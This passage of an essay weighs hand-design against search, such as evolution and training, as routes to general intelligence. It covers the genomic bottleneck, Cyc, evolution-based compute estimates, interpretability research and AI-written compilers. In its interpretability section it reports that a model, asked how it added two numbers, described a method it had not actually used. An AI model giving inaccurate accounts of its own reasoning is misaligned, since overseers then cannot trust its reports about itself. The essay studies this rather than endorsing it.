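So Sutton seems right about the eventual outcome if data and computing keep growing, and Brooks is right that knowledge is valuable until then. In this experiment, knowing that objects can move around in a picture made up for a couple of hundred million photographs. Where examples are scarce or each trial is expensive, such knowledge may always be useful.

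Chess is a mixed example too. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second and evaluated them using about 8,000 features, many of which its designers had worked out with grandmasters. Stockfish, today's strongest program, looks ahead using a procedure that people wrote and keep refining, and evaluates positions with a small trained network. Its developers removed the last hand-written evaluation rules in 2023.

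### When each method wins

These cases suggest that hand-design works better where a few principles determine the solution, and search works better where success depends on very many irregular details. Image recognition fits this pattern well, because there is no short theory of what dogs look like. The logic function EQU in Avida, for which people wrote a shorter program than evolution usually found, also fits well, and flight fits fairly well.

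Search beat an experienced contractor at designing the ST5 antenna, even though only four equations govern everything the antenna does. Engineers can use those equations to calculate how a given wire will radiate, but not to work back from the coverage they want to the shape of the wire. Whether people can reason backwards from the goal to the parts may therefore matter more than how simple the governing equations are. If people can only check a proposed design, they do better to let a machine propose thousands, as long as each check is quick.

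Checking a design for the minimal cell was slow, because synthesising one genome took up to three weeks. Success depended on irregular details, as the rule requires for search to win, but there are 2^901, or about 10^271, ways to choose which of 901 genes to keep, so a blind search would have been hopeless. The researchers needed knowledge to choose the few genomes worth building, and experiments to find out where that knowledge was wrong.

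Enzymes pose a different problem. Under the rule, they belonged to search in 2008 and partly to design by 2025. Proteins were as irregular as before, but people had become better at predicting them. How the rule classifies a task therefore depends partly on what people know about it at the time, so the rule cannot show that a task will always need search. This limit also applies to learning algorithms, however the rule classifies them now.

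In nearly every case, the most successful method combined hand-design and search. Directed evolution began with a designed enzyme, because random mutations have nothing to improve in a protein that doesn't catalyse the reaction at all. The computational designers began with evolved proteins and searched among millions of variants. NASA's team wrote the simulator and the scoring function, and AlexNet's makers chose its layers. Thompson's circuit comes closest to pure search and is the least useful of these products.

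Counting the wins on each side would be misleading, because people remember these cases for being surprising. Researchers rarely publish a paper about an evolutionary algorithm that loses to the textbook solution. Suppose engineers tried both methods on 100 tasks and design won 90 times. If they wrote up half of search's ten wins but only one in 30 of design's, readers would hear of five wins for search and three for design.

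A fairer comparison would choose the tasks before anyone knew the results. AI Impacts started a list of over 30, including jumping, pumping blood, detecting sound and storing energy. For each, it proposed to record how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's performance, then to match it, then to double it. The list is also biased, because it consists of things that animals and plants already do and so leaves out things that only engineers have produced, such as radios and Moon rockets.

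## How much of an intelligent system has to be designed

The designers of AlexNet chose its layers and its learning algorithm, and training set its parameters. Premise 3, that general intelligence needs complexity of the evolved kind, could refer to the designed part or the learned part. A trained mind probably has to be complicated because the world is. The learning algorithm that produces it may be much simpler, as Turing supposed when he compared a child's brain to a new notebook. In humans, the genome limits how much can be built into the brain before learning begins.

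### The genomic bottleneck

At 37 bits per synapse, the list of a human brain's connections comes to about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, sets this figure against the whole genome, which holds about 6 × 10^9 bits. Even if every base described wiring, the list would be some 600,000 times too long to fit. (Zador says "at least six orders of magnitude", but his own figures give 5.8.)

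A small enough animal's genome can hold a full list of the connections between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which ones connect has 302², or about 91,000, entries, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million bits. The wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. A human genome can hold only rules for wiring and learning, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

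A rule for wiring a network can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size, though not a useful one. Zador's more interesting example is a rule to find whichever network plays Go best, which takes one sentence to state but an enormous number of games to carry out.

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, citing colts that can walk within hours of birth and spiders that are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. He therefore thinks that training an artificial network has to accomplish what both evolution and learning do for an animal, so he would expect it to need more examples than a child does. One system for answering questions about pictures learned from over ten million labelled examples. A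 child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for about four months to get that many answers.

### Networks built from a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can produce a large network that works before it has learned anything. One of their networks recognised handwritten digits and had 636,010 parameters. A second, much smaller network served as the genome. It took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly they should connect.

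The researchers trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one's output, and repeated this 500 times. They then measured how well the rebuilt network did without further training:

| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
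| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed 3,570-fold played from the start almost as well as a fully trained one.

The compressed networks had a head start but learned no faster afterwards. A network compressed on digits was slightly slower than a random network at learning to recognise clothes. Compression worked better for controlling a simulated cheetah. Ordinary networks often learned to move the cheetah forward by tumbling or by sliding on its back, but networks rebuilt from a genome made it run normally. They also adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half. However, that genome was only 4.9 times smaller than the network.

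Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biologically unrealistic, because it copies what the large network has learned back into the genome. The compression also falls far short of the 600,000-fold gap in humans. In principle, the smallest genome that can give every neuron its own label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might compress further, but nobody has shown that a brain-sized network compressed this way would still work.

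Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, combined a small genome with repeated modules. Their network read a stream of bits and reported whether the last n of them contained an odd number of ones, for every n up to 40. Each step up in n added a copy of the same module, much as gene duplication adds a copy of a gene, and only the links between modules differed. With 39 modules of 80 neurons, there are

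38 × 80² = 243,200 links

A generating network with three layers of 16 neurons produced all the links, and the number of parameters to train hardly grew as n increased. When the modules were small, the generated links also withstood random changes better than directly trained ones.

Other work gives weaker support for the same conclusion. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compressed genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired networks. However, the random sample contained only 65 competent networks, and the study did not try other compact encodings. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome gives a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a single value. This seems closer to real development, since identical twins have different brains.

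### Kurzweil's million lines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to estimate that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. Gizmodo's *Reverse Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reports that the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski agreed with him. Kurzweil started from 800 million bytes for the whole genome, compressed this to 50 million, and assigned half to the brain. He equated these 25 million bytes with a million lines of code.

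He knew that an adult brain contains far more information than this. In an earlier version of the argument, Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he estimated that the brain's connections hold a million times as much as the genome. He attributed this to the genome specifying processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves.

The last step of the calculation compares a compressed genome with uncompressed code. A line of Linux takes about 37 bytes uncompressed but only about four compressed, so 25 million compressed bytes correspond to more than six million lines. Half of the functional genome is 39 MB, which would correspond to about ten million lines, ten times Kurzweil's figure but a quarter of the size of Linux.

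The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, rejected the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. In his view, the genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic, and the brain forms through interactions among billions of cells. He gives the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Its effects depend on several other proteins, and biologists had to discover them by experiment. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. He considers the program to be the organism's development, so deriving a brain from a genome would require simulating that development too.

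Kurzweil answered that he had used the genome only to estimate the design's complexity, and had not proposed to derive the design from it. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of what grows from it if later steps keep adding information. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip, for example, doesn't reveal how much information Microsoft Word contains.

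Word came from outside the chip, because programmers wrote it and someone installed it. A brain also gets information from outside, through experience, so Myers is right that the genome's size doesn't limit the complexity of an adult mind. But nobody installs a design in an embryo, and chemistry can't supply one, as the Minecraft example showed. Kurzweil's limit therefore holds for the part of the brain that natural selection designed, apart from whatever the egg adds.

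Myers was also right about the practical difficulty. He predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein sequence and get a complete account of what the protein does. Programs can now predict the folded shapes of most proteins, a problem he had listed as unsolved, but biologists still can't explain 40 genes in the minimal cell. A short program can also be hard to find, because there are 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes.

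*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) offers a view that fits both positions. It compares the genome to a generative model, such as a neural network that has learned to produce pictures of faces from a short list of numbers. In this view, the genome is a compressed description of the organism, which evolution adjusts and development decodes. Most traits depend on many genes, just as the nose in a picture depends on many of the numbers. If this view is right, the design can't be read directly off the sequence, but the sequence still limits how much design there can be.

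### Many mechanisms or one learner

Psychologists disagree about what evolution put into that limited space. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife, with many specialised mechanisms for problems that human ancestors faced. Their best-known evidence comes from a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Usually fewer than a quarter get it right when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most do when a rule of the same form is about catching someone who takes a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Cosmides and Tooby inferred that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats, though critics think the wording of the puzzles explains the difference.

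Evidence for a more general learner comes from animals whose brains received unusual input. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group reported redirecting nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets learned to use that part to respond to light. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual and auditory areas is quite similar, which suggests that one basic circuit can do many jobs.

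He also describes cases in which innate and learned abilities work together. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but they have to learn to tell individual faces apart. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they leave the nest, and the map's contents depend on where they are.

This dispute can't be settled from the size of the genome. Half of the functional genome could hold 39,000 one-kilobyte mechanisms, or one learning algorithm with a lot of space left over. But even a brain made of 39,000 separate mechanisms would need fewer instructions than Linux.

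Engineers may not have to reproduce most of the brain's innate functions, since an AI doesn't need to regulate a heartbeat or fear spiders. Zador is less optimistic, arguing that what people call general intelligence closely matches human abilities, so only a machine with a brain-like structure could have it.

When he wrote this in 2019, he could say that artificial networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language or common sense. Language models have since learned to write fluently from random starting parameters, so a network doesn't need innate grammar to produce grammatical text. But these models need far more language than a child does. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13. Innate structure could account for part of that roughly 150,000-fold gap, and so could a better learning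 algorithm or the child's other senses.

### Byrnes's division of labour

Steven Byrnes made the most detailed case for designing the learning algorithm in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He opposes a scenario in which an automatic search does most of the design work for a learner that then becomes generally intelligent on its own, while its makers have no idea how it learns. His main argument runs as follows:

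1. Search is the best way to design algorithms that are cheap to run and too complicated for people to write.
2. Trained models, such as image classifiers, fit this description. They can run thousands of times a second, and they are complicated because trucks and dogs are.
3. Learning algorithms don't fit it. They can take weeks on a supercomputer, and they rest on a few general principles, for example that things seen once are likely to appear again.
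4. So people should design learning algorithms, and learning algorithms should produce trained models.

The cost in step 3 matters because a search learns little from each round. Suppose a company tests 1,000 learning algorithms at once, each for a month, and keeps the best. Each round adds at most ten bits, so a year of this adds

12 × 10 = 120 bits, or 15 bytes

That is less than a typical line of code. (Gentler selection, which keeps more than one variant, could add more, and programmers who study the failures could learn much more.)

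Byrnes also appeals to history. People invented the well-known learning algorithms, just as they invented aircraft without breeding them. He suggests a different analogy with biology:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that defines and trains a model |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained model behaves |

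In this picture, programmers take the place of evolution, but Byrnes expects them to use search for details such as how fast each part of a network should learn. He guesses that the layout of the human cortex takes hundreds or a few thousand bits to specify, and that programmers could find them through trial and error or hints from neuroscience.

He also expects systems found by search to be slower by orders of magnitude. A search that has to discover the need to sort lists, for example, may produce a system that sorts by multiplying large matrices, which wastes the chip's ability to compare numbers directly. One commenter thought the slowdown would be well under tenfold for nearly any useful algorithm, because engineers can choose a type of network that suits the hardware.

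The objection that has held up best is that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could answer questions about an article it had never seen when given the text, with no change to its parameters. This looks like learning, and the procedure it used came from training, not from a programmer. Byrnes replied that such a model can't keep building on new knowledge without further training, partly because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. That limit was about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3, but some later models can handle a million or more, which weakens his reply. A model that retains nothing after a conversation ends still differs from a person, though, because a person can remember it.

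Another commenter objected that search had already found learning algorithms. Byrnes calculated that the search in the example they discussed had supplied at most 104 bits. He guessed that the human-written code would run to thousands of lines.

### Writing the knowledge by hand

If Byrnes is right, people who try to write the learned part themselves should fail. The largest attempt is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. His team wrote down common sense in a logical language, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that people stop buying things when they die. Lenat expected that once the program had enough of these facts, it could learn the rest by reading.

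In 1986, Douglas Lenat estimated that his Cyc project would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is 120 assertions for every rule in Lenat's estimate, written at about 60 per person per working day.

Some common-sense facts contradict each other. For example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. The team therefore divided the knowledge into thousands of contexts, each consistent within itself. Drawing conclusions from so many assertions was also slow, so they wrote over a thousand special-purpose reasoning programs.

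Cyc has had paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help researchers find suitable patients for their studies. But it never became able to learn most things by reading, and it did not become generally intelligent. Its budget averaged only $5 million a year, far less than companies now spend on language models, so its failure doesn't prove that the method could never work. Still, it had 40 years to succeed, and programs that learned from text became better than Cyc at answering ordinary questions.

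### Six hundred lines

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy has published some short programs for training language models. One of them, nanoGPT, consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each, one that defines the network and one that trains it. It can train a model the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in about four days on eight graphics chips.

The two files take up about 30 kB. The model has 124 million parameters, which need about 500 MB at four bytes each:

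500,000,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 17,000

The trained model is about 17,000 times as large as the code that produced it. The extra information comes from the training text, which takes up about 17 GB. The ratio is higher for larger models. The biggest Llama 3.1 model, which is the same general type of network, has 405 billion parameters, or 810 GB at two bytes each.

These 600 lines rely on PyTorch, a large library that people also wrote by hand. But most of that library exists to make training fast and to support other kinds of model. In 2026 Karpathy published microgpt, which trains a tiny language model in about 200 lines of Python without any such library. Building a large model takes much more work than writing a short program like these. A company needs far more code, to coordinate thousands of chips and to select the data, and it usually pays people to write and rate example answers.

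The parameter count exaggerates how much a model has learned, because engineers can often store each parameter in half a byte with little loss of quality. For the 124-million-parameter model, this would reduce the ratio from 17,000 to about 2,000. Even then, people wrote hardly any of the finished system.

### Is a mind too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that any division of labour will help. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that the brain is a complex system, meaning roughly one whose behaviour depends on its whole history and not just its last few states. They claim that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the human mind in software, and that this requires a mathematical model that can predict what the mind will do. They conclude that AGI is impossible because no complex system can be modelled in this way.

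William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that existing mathematics can't do this. To prove it impossible, they would have to rule out every method not yet invented. He adds that specialists in complex systems whom they cite say such systems can be understood.

Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs an emulation, which would copy how the brain works. Most AI researchers would be satisfied with a program that gets similar results in its own way. The program needn't be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport would accept a car that has fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

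A simpler problem with their argument is that natural selection produced human minds without a mathematical model of anything. Thompson's evolved circuit also worked before anyone could predict its behaviour. If nobody can model a mind, nobody can design one part by part from a complete theory, but people might still produce one by writing a learning algorithm and training a system with it.

Landgrebe and Smith reject that too, because they think no sample of training material could be adequate for learning language. They call mastery of language necessary and sufficient for AGI. People now hold long conversations with language models, so anyone who defends Landgrebe and Smith's position has to explain why the models' ability to converse doesn't count as mastery.

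### Where the complexity has to be

Premise 3 is plausible for a finished mind. Nobody has come close to writing down by hand what an adult knows, and Cyc is the best evidence of how hard that is. But this complexity comes mainly from experience. Evolution supplied at most 78 MB of information for the entire human body, about half the size of Linux's compressed source code, plus whatever the egg adds. The code that trains a language model is thousands of times smaller than 78 MB.

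Engineers don't have to reproduce the brain's genetic instructions. They used convolution in AlexNet without knowing how any genome wires an eye to a brain. This answers a possible defense of the premise, that the kind of complexity matters more than the amount. People can understand Linux's modules one at a time, but natural selection didn't require the brain's instructions to be equally tidy, and 39 MB of tangled instructions might be harder to design than any program people have written.

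Current language models also depend partly on learning procedures that came from training, such as the one GPT-3 used on unfamiliar articles. People wrote the outer learning algorithm, which found this inner one by search. If the inner algorithm turns out to account for most of what a general intelligence can do, premise 3 will be closer to the truth than Byrnes thinks, even though the code people wrote would still fit on a few pages.

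## What search costs, and what changes when machines do the engineering

Premise 4 is that search can produce the complexity of a general intelligence with a practical amount of computing. Natural selection is the only search known to have produced a human mind, so one way to test the premise is to estimate how much computing it would take to repeat that search.

### The evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when someone could afford to train an AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She based one estimate on all the computation that nervous systems have done since neurons first evolved. She measured it in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication.

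Most animals of the past billion years were tiny. Cotra therefore assumed that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode worm, equivalent to about 10^4 operations per second, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment:

10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

A billion years is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, but the other two numbers are uncertain by much more than that difference. At her figure of 10^15 operations per second for a human brain, the brains of everyone alive today perform nearly as many operations per second as the worms' do, but there were no people for almost all of that time.

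This estimate is called the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt later derived upper bounds from energy use and got slightly lower numbers, 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had counted neurons instead. They put 10^25 neurons in the world's animals, mostly in insects, and asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of them in one year. Their answer was between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, or 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry a simulation would have to include. (Their own inputs seem to give 10^34 for the slow end, not 10^31. That makes 3 × 10^41 operations in total, close to Cotra's figure.)

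The largest known training run is that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Companies no longer publish such numbers reliably, so there may have been larger ones. The gap is

10^41 ÷ (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14

or 200 trillion training runs the size of Grok 4's. Anthropic has said that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^25 operations. This comes to about 10^18 operations per dollar. At that price, repeating evolution would cost 10^23 dollars, which is about a billion years of the world's economic output.

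Neither estimate includes the animals' surroundings. If the simulated world had as much computing power as the simulated brains, each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10^10 operations per second. That is roughly one good gaming graphics card for every patch 60 metres square, which is enough to draw the landscape but far too little to simulate the chemistry of every worm in the soil.

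An engineer could skip much of evolution's search, though. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection wasn't directed at producing intelligence. A cleverer animal may need more food and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous place it may die before its learning is of any use. Much of selection went into races between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. They thought that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but could find no good basis for choosing among these figures. The gap is a little over 14 orders of magnitude, so saving 5 or 10 would be too little, while saving 25 would be far more than enough.

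### Estimates that don't repeat evolution

Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a tenth of the weight in her forecast. Epoch AI summarises her other estimates, most of which start from the processing power of one human brain:

| What the estimate assumes | Operations (median) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training takes about as much computing as a person's brain does by age 32, with an allowance for less efficient engineering | 10^28 | 20 | 5% |
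| A brain-sized network, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 200,000 | 15% |
| A brain-sized network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 2 million | 10% |
| A brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20 billion | 20% |
| Repeating the evolution of nervous systems | 10^41 | 200 trillion | 10% |

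The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all of these are too low. Three of the rows differ only in how long it takes to tell whether a change to the network improved it. The longer the wait, the more computing each trial takes, and the median for weeks or years is 100,000 times the median for seconds or minutes.

The number of operations needed for a given result also falls as people invent better networks and training methods. Cotra assumed that this would make computing about 30 per cent more effective each year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later estimate, also from Epoch, of 200 per cent, which means the same computing achieves three times as much each year. This difference is the main reason her forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. Most of these gains came from design, so the amount of computing a search needs depends heavily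 on how well people design the system that does the searching.

### Why training needs fewer trials than selection

A simple form of selection changes a network's parameters at random, measures the error again and keeps the change if the error fell. Each trial produces a single number. Gradient training runs the network forwards to get its answer, then works backwards from the error, using calculus to find how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. The two passes together take about as much computation as three ordinary runs, and they show which way to move every parameter.

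To get the same information by trial for the smallest GPT-2, someone would have to change each of its 124 million parameters separately and run the network 124 million times instead of three.

Selection can make progress without knowing all that, but the progress is slow. For a small step of a given length, the gradient gives the direction that reduces the error most. A random step of the same length is as likely to do harm as good, and with n parameters its typical effect is only 1/√n as large:

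1 ÷ √124,000,000 ≈ 1/11,000

The best of a million random steps would be about 4.9 times better than this typical one, but it would achieve only about 1/2,300 as much as the gradient step, which takes three runs.

This slightly understates what selection can do. Good evolutionary algorithms combine information from all their trials, and sex combines useful mutations that arose in different individuals. But the advantage of gradients is large enough to remain after these corrections. Cotra's genome-based estimate is 100 million times lower than her evolution anchor because, as Epoch explains, it assumes that gradient-based search is far more efficient than natural selection was.

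Gradients work only if the error changes smoothly with the parameters and the computer has a formula for every step from one to the other. Nobody has a formula that connects one base of DNA to an animal's number of grandchildren. Training by reward also loses part of the advantage of gradients. If a model works on a program for an hour and the only feedback is whether the program passed its tests, the trainers have to estimate from many attempts which of the model's thousands of choices were good. An ordinary gradient doesn't add layers to a network or change what kind of network it is, so people usually make those choices.

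### Whether evolution was lucky

Even the figure of 10^41 operations assumes that one planet's worth of evolution is enough. Shulman and Bostrom ask how anyone could know this. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one in 10^1000 of them. In either case, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved, so the fact that it evolved here seems to provide no evidence about how hard it was. This is called an observation selection effect. If it evolves on only one such planet in a million, someone who wanted to repeat evolution should expect to need 10^47 operations.

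Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom work through two rules. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour, other things being equal, hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence is common, there are 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so anyone who follows this rule will be practically certain that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve. Many people are suspicious of a rule that gives such certainty with almost no evidence from biology. Anyone who follows it will also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, if they considered this even slightly possible beforehand.

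Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. Every evolved observer has intelligent ancestors, so the existence of those ancestors is not evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. But features that observers don't need, such as the echolocation bats use to find their way in the dark, can still be evidence of how hard those features are to evolve. If it is equally likely beforehand that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of inhabited planets, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

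Intelligence in animals outside the human line is evidence of the same kind. Octopuses remember, use tools and signal to each other, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. One captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food, without training. Evolution therefore produced fairly clever animals from ancestors with very simple nervous systems several times, which is hard to explain if doing so required extraordinary luck.

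Evolution may have needed luck before or after that stretch. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and the evolution of neurons could have been the improbable step. An octopus's way of thinking may also be a dead end, like an old chess program that plays very well but can't be extended to anything else. No other species has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to reach it may prevent others from following, since humans have occupied that niche and driven many species to extinction.

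They also use the timing. Assume that intelligence required n hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the few planets where all the steps happened in time, the share that finished within the first fraction f of the habitable period is

f^n

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have another 1.1 billion before its oceans evaporate, so f, the fraction of that total time already past, is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would have finished as early as ours did. With 100 hard steps, only one in five billion would have. So there were probably only a few such steps, and ordinary selection accounts for the rest. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one is likely to have happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

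In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that one hard step could be enough to make designing a general intelligence intractable. She conjectures that the difficulty of finding an intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length. On her account, the human mind combines an "easy" part, which selection could improve gradually, with a "hard" part that appeared by luck in a chimp-like ancestor. If the hard part had 1,000 bits that all had to be right, and partly correct versions were useless, finding it could take up to 2^1000 (about 10^301) tries. She concludes that engineers would have to copy the hard part from the brain.

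Commenters objected that chimpanzees already show many of the relevant abilities, and that engineers need to find only one working program, and there may be many. Kosoy later called her treatment of observation selection badly oversimplified.

I think trained models are now better evidence than anything in the fossil record. Our existence doesn't depend on language models working, so no selection effect hides failed training runs. Models trained from random parameters can write programs, translate and prove theorems. If those abilities depend on a hard part of the kind Kosoy described, training found it without needing trials on a billion planets. She could still answer that the hard part is some further ability the models lack.

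### No line of code to correct

Suppose a hospital's program recommends the wrong dose of a drug. If people wrote the program, a programmer can find the line with the mistake and change it. If the program is a language model, the answer comes from billions of parameters, most of which also affect its answers about other things. Its developers can train it further on correct examples, but they then have to test whether the dose is right and whether the change has broken anything else.

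Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that this makes neural networks unlike nearly everything else engineers build. Engineers can't take out one part, check it by itself and put in a better one, and they can't easily connect a network's internal knowledge to a map or database that people already trust. Further training also tends to destroy what a network learned earlier, unless its developers keep showing it the old examples. Erden blames these problems on how networks spread their knowledge over far more parameters than the task needs.

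Interpretability researchers have had some success in studying what happens inside trained models, so Erden goes too far in calling the inside of these networks totally incomprehensible. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that stood for Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

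The same researchers said that their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out a good deal. They also found that one can't simply ask the model. It added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when they asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn to at school. (These are a company's reports about its own product.)

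Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described language models in which they had forced most of the connections to zero. They could trace complete mechanisms for some simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark. They wrote that going beyond tens of millions of active connections without losing this clarity remained a challenge. The largest ordinary models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

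Researchers can sometimes find out how a model produced a particular answer, but nobody can read through a large model and list what it will do. Its developers have to rely mostly on testing, and even many tests can miss rare failures.

### Affordable for whom, and for what

Premise 4 is false if "search" means repeating natural selection. That would take about 10^14 times the resources available, and more if evolution was lucky. Clever shortcuts might make the search feasible, but someone would have to think of them, and the result would then owe a lot to design.

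The premise is much stronger if search includes gradient-based training of a network that people designed. Companies clearly think they can afford this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends about as much every two days as Cyc cost over 40 years.

It is still unclear whether this will produce general intelligence. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its index of AI capabilities. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But companies can try such systems out on an employee's work, which is very different from the blind search the evolution anchor describes.

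### Programs that machines write

Hand-design, as defined at the start, is work that people do. AI systems now write large programs too, and not by testing random changes, so the question of whether people can match evolution needs some adjustment.

Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. His account, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports that they produced 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, or 20 cents per line. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, but its code is far below the standard of the Space Shuttle's.

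These are the company's own figures, and the project had more human help than the figures show. The title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly includes "Almost", because Carlini wrote the tests and arranged how the agents would share the work. The agents could also find files their compiler had compiled wrongly by comparing it with GCC, an established compiler written by people. The new compiler still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on an ordinary PC, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke something that had worked.

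Very little of this compiler can have come from trial and error during the project. If every session had picked the best of 1,000 alternatives, 2,000 sessions would have added at most

2,000 × 10 = 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kB

If the code compresses as well as Linux does, to about four bytes per line, 100,000 lines come to about 400 kB. Nearly everything else came from the model's training, which included a lot of code by people who had written compilers.

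People can read and understand the resulting code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, discusses a review of the compiler by Chris Lattner, who started the widely used compiler project LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, and concluded that AI was automating the writing of code, which made design and stewardship more important. He could reach this conclusion only because the compiler had recognisable parts. A programmer can find and fix a faulty part, whoever wrote it.

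A larger example followed in July. Bun is a popular set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory mistakes. The translation took 11 days and covered 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

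The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main steps. Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, and each change went through two hostile reviews before it was accepted. The translation took about two days, but at the end nothing compiled. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing about 1,600 compiler errors.

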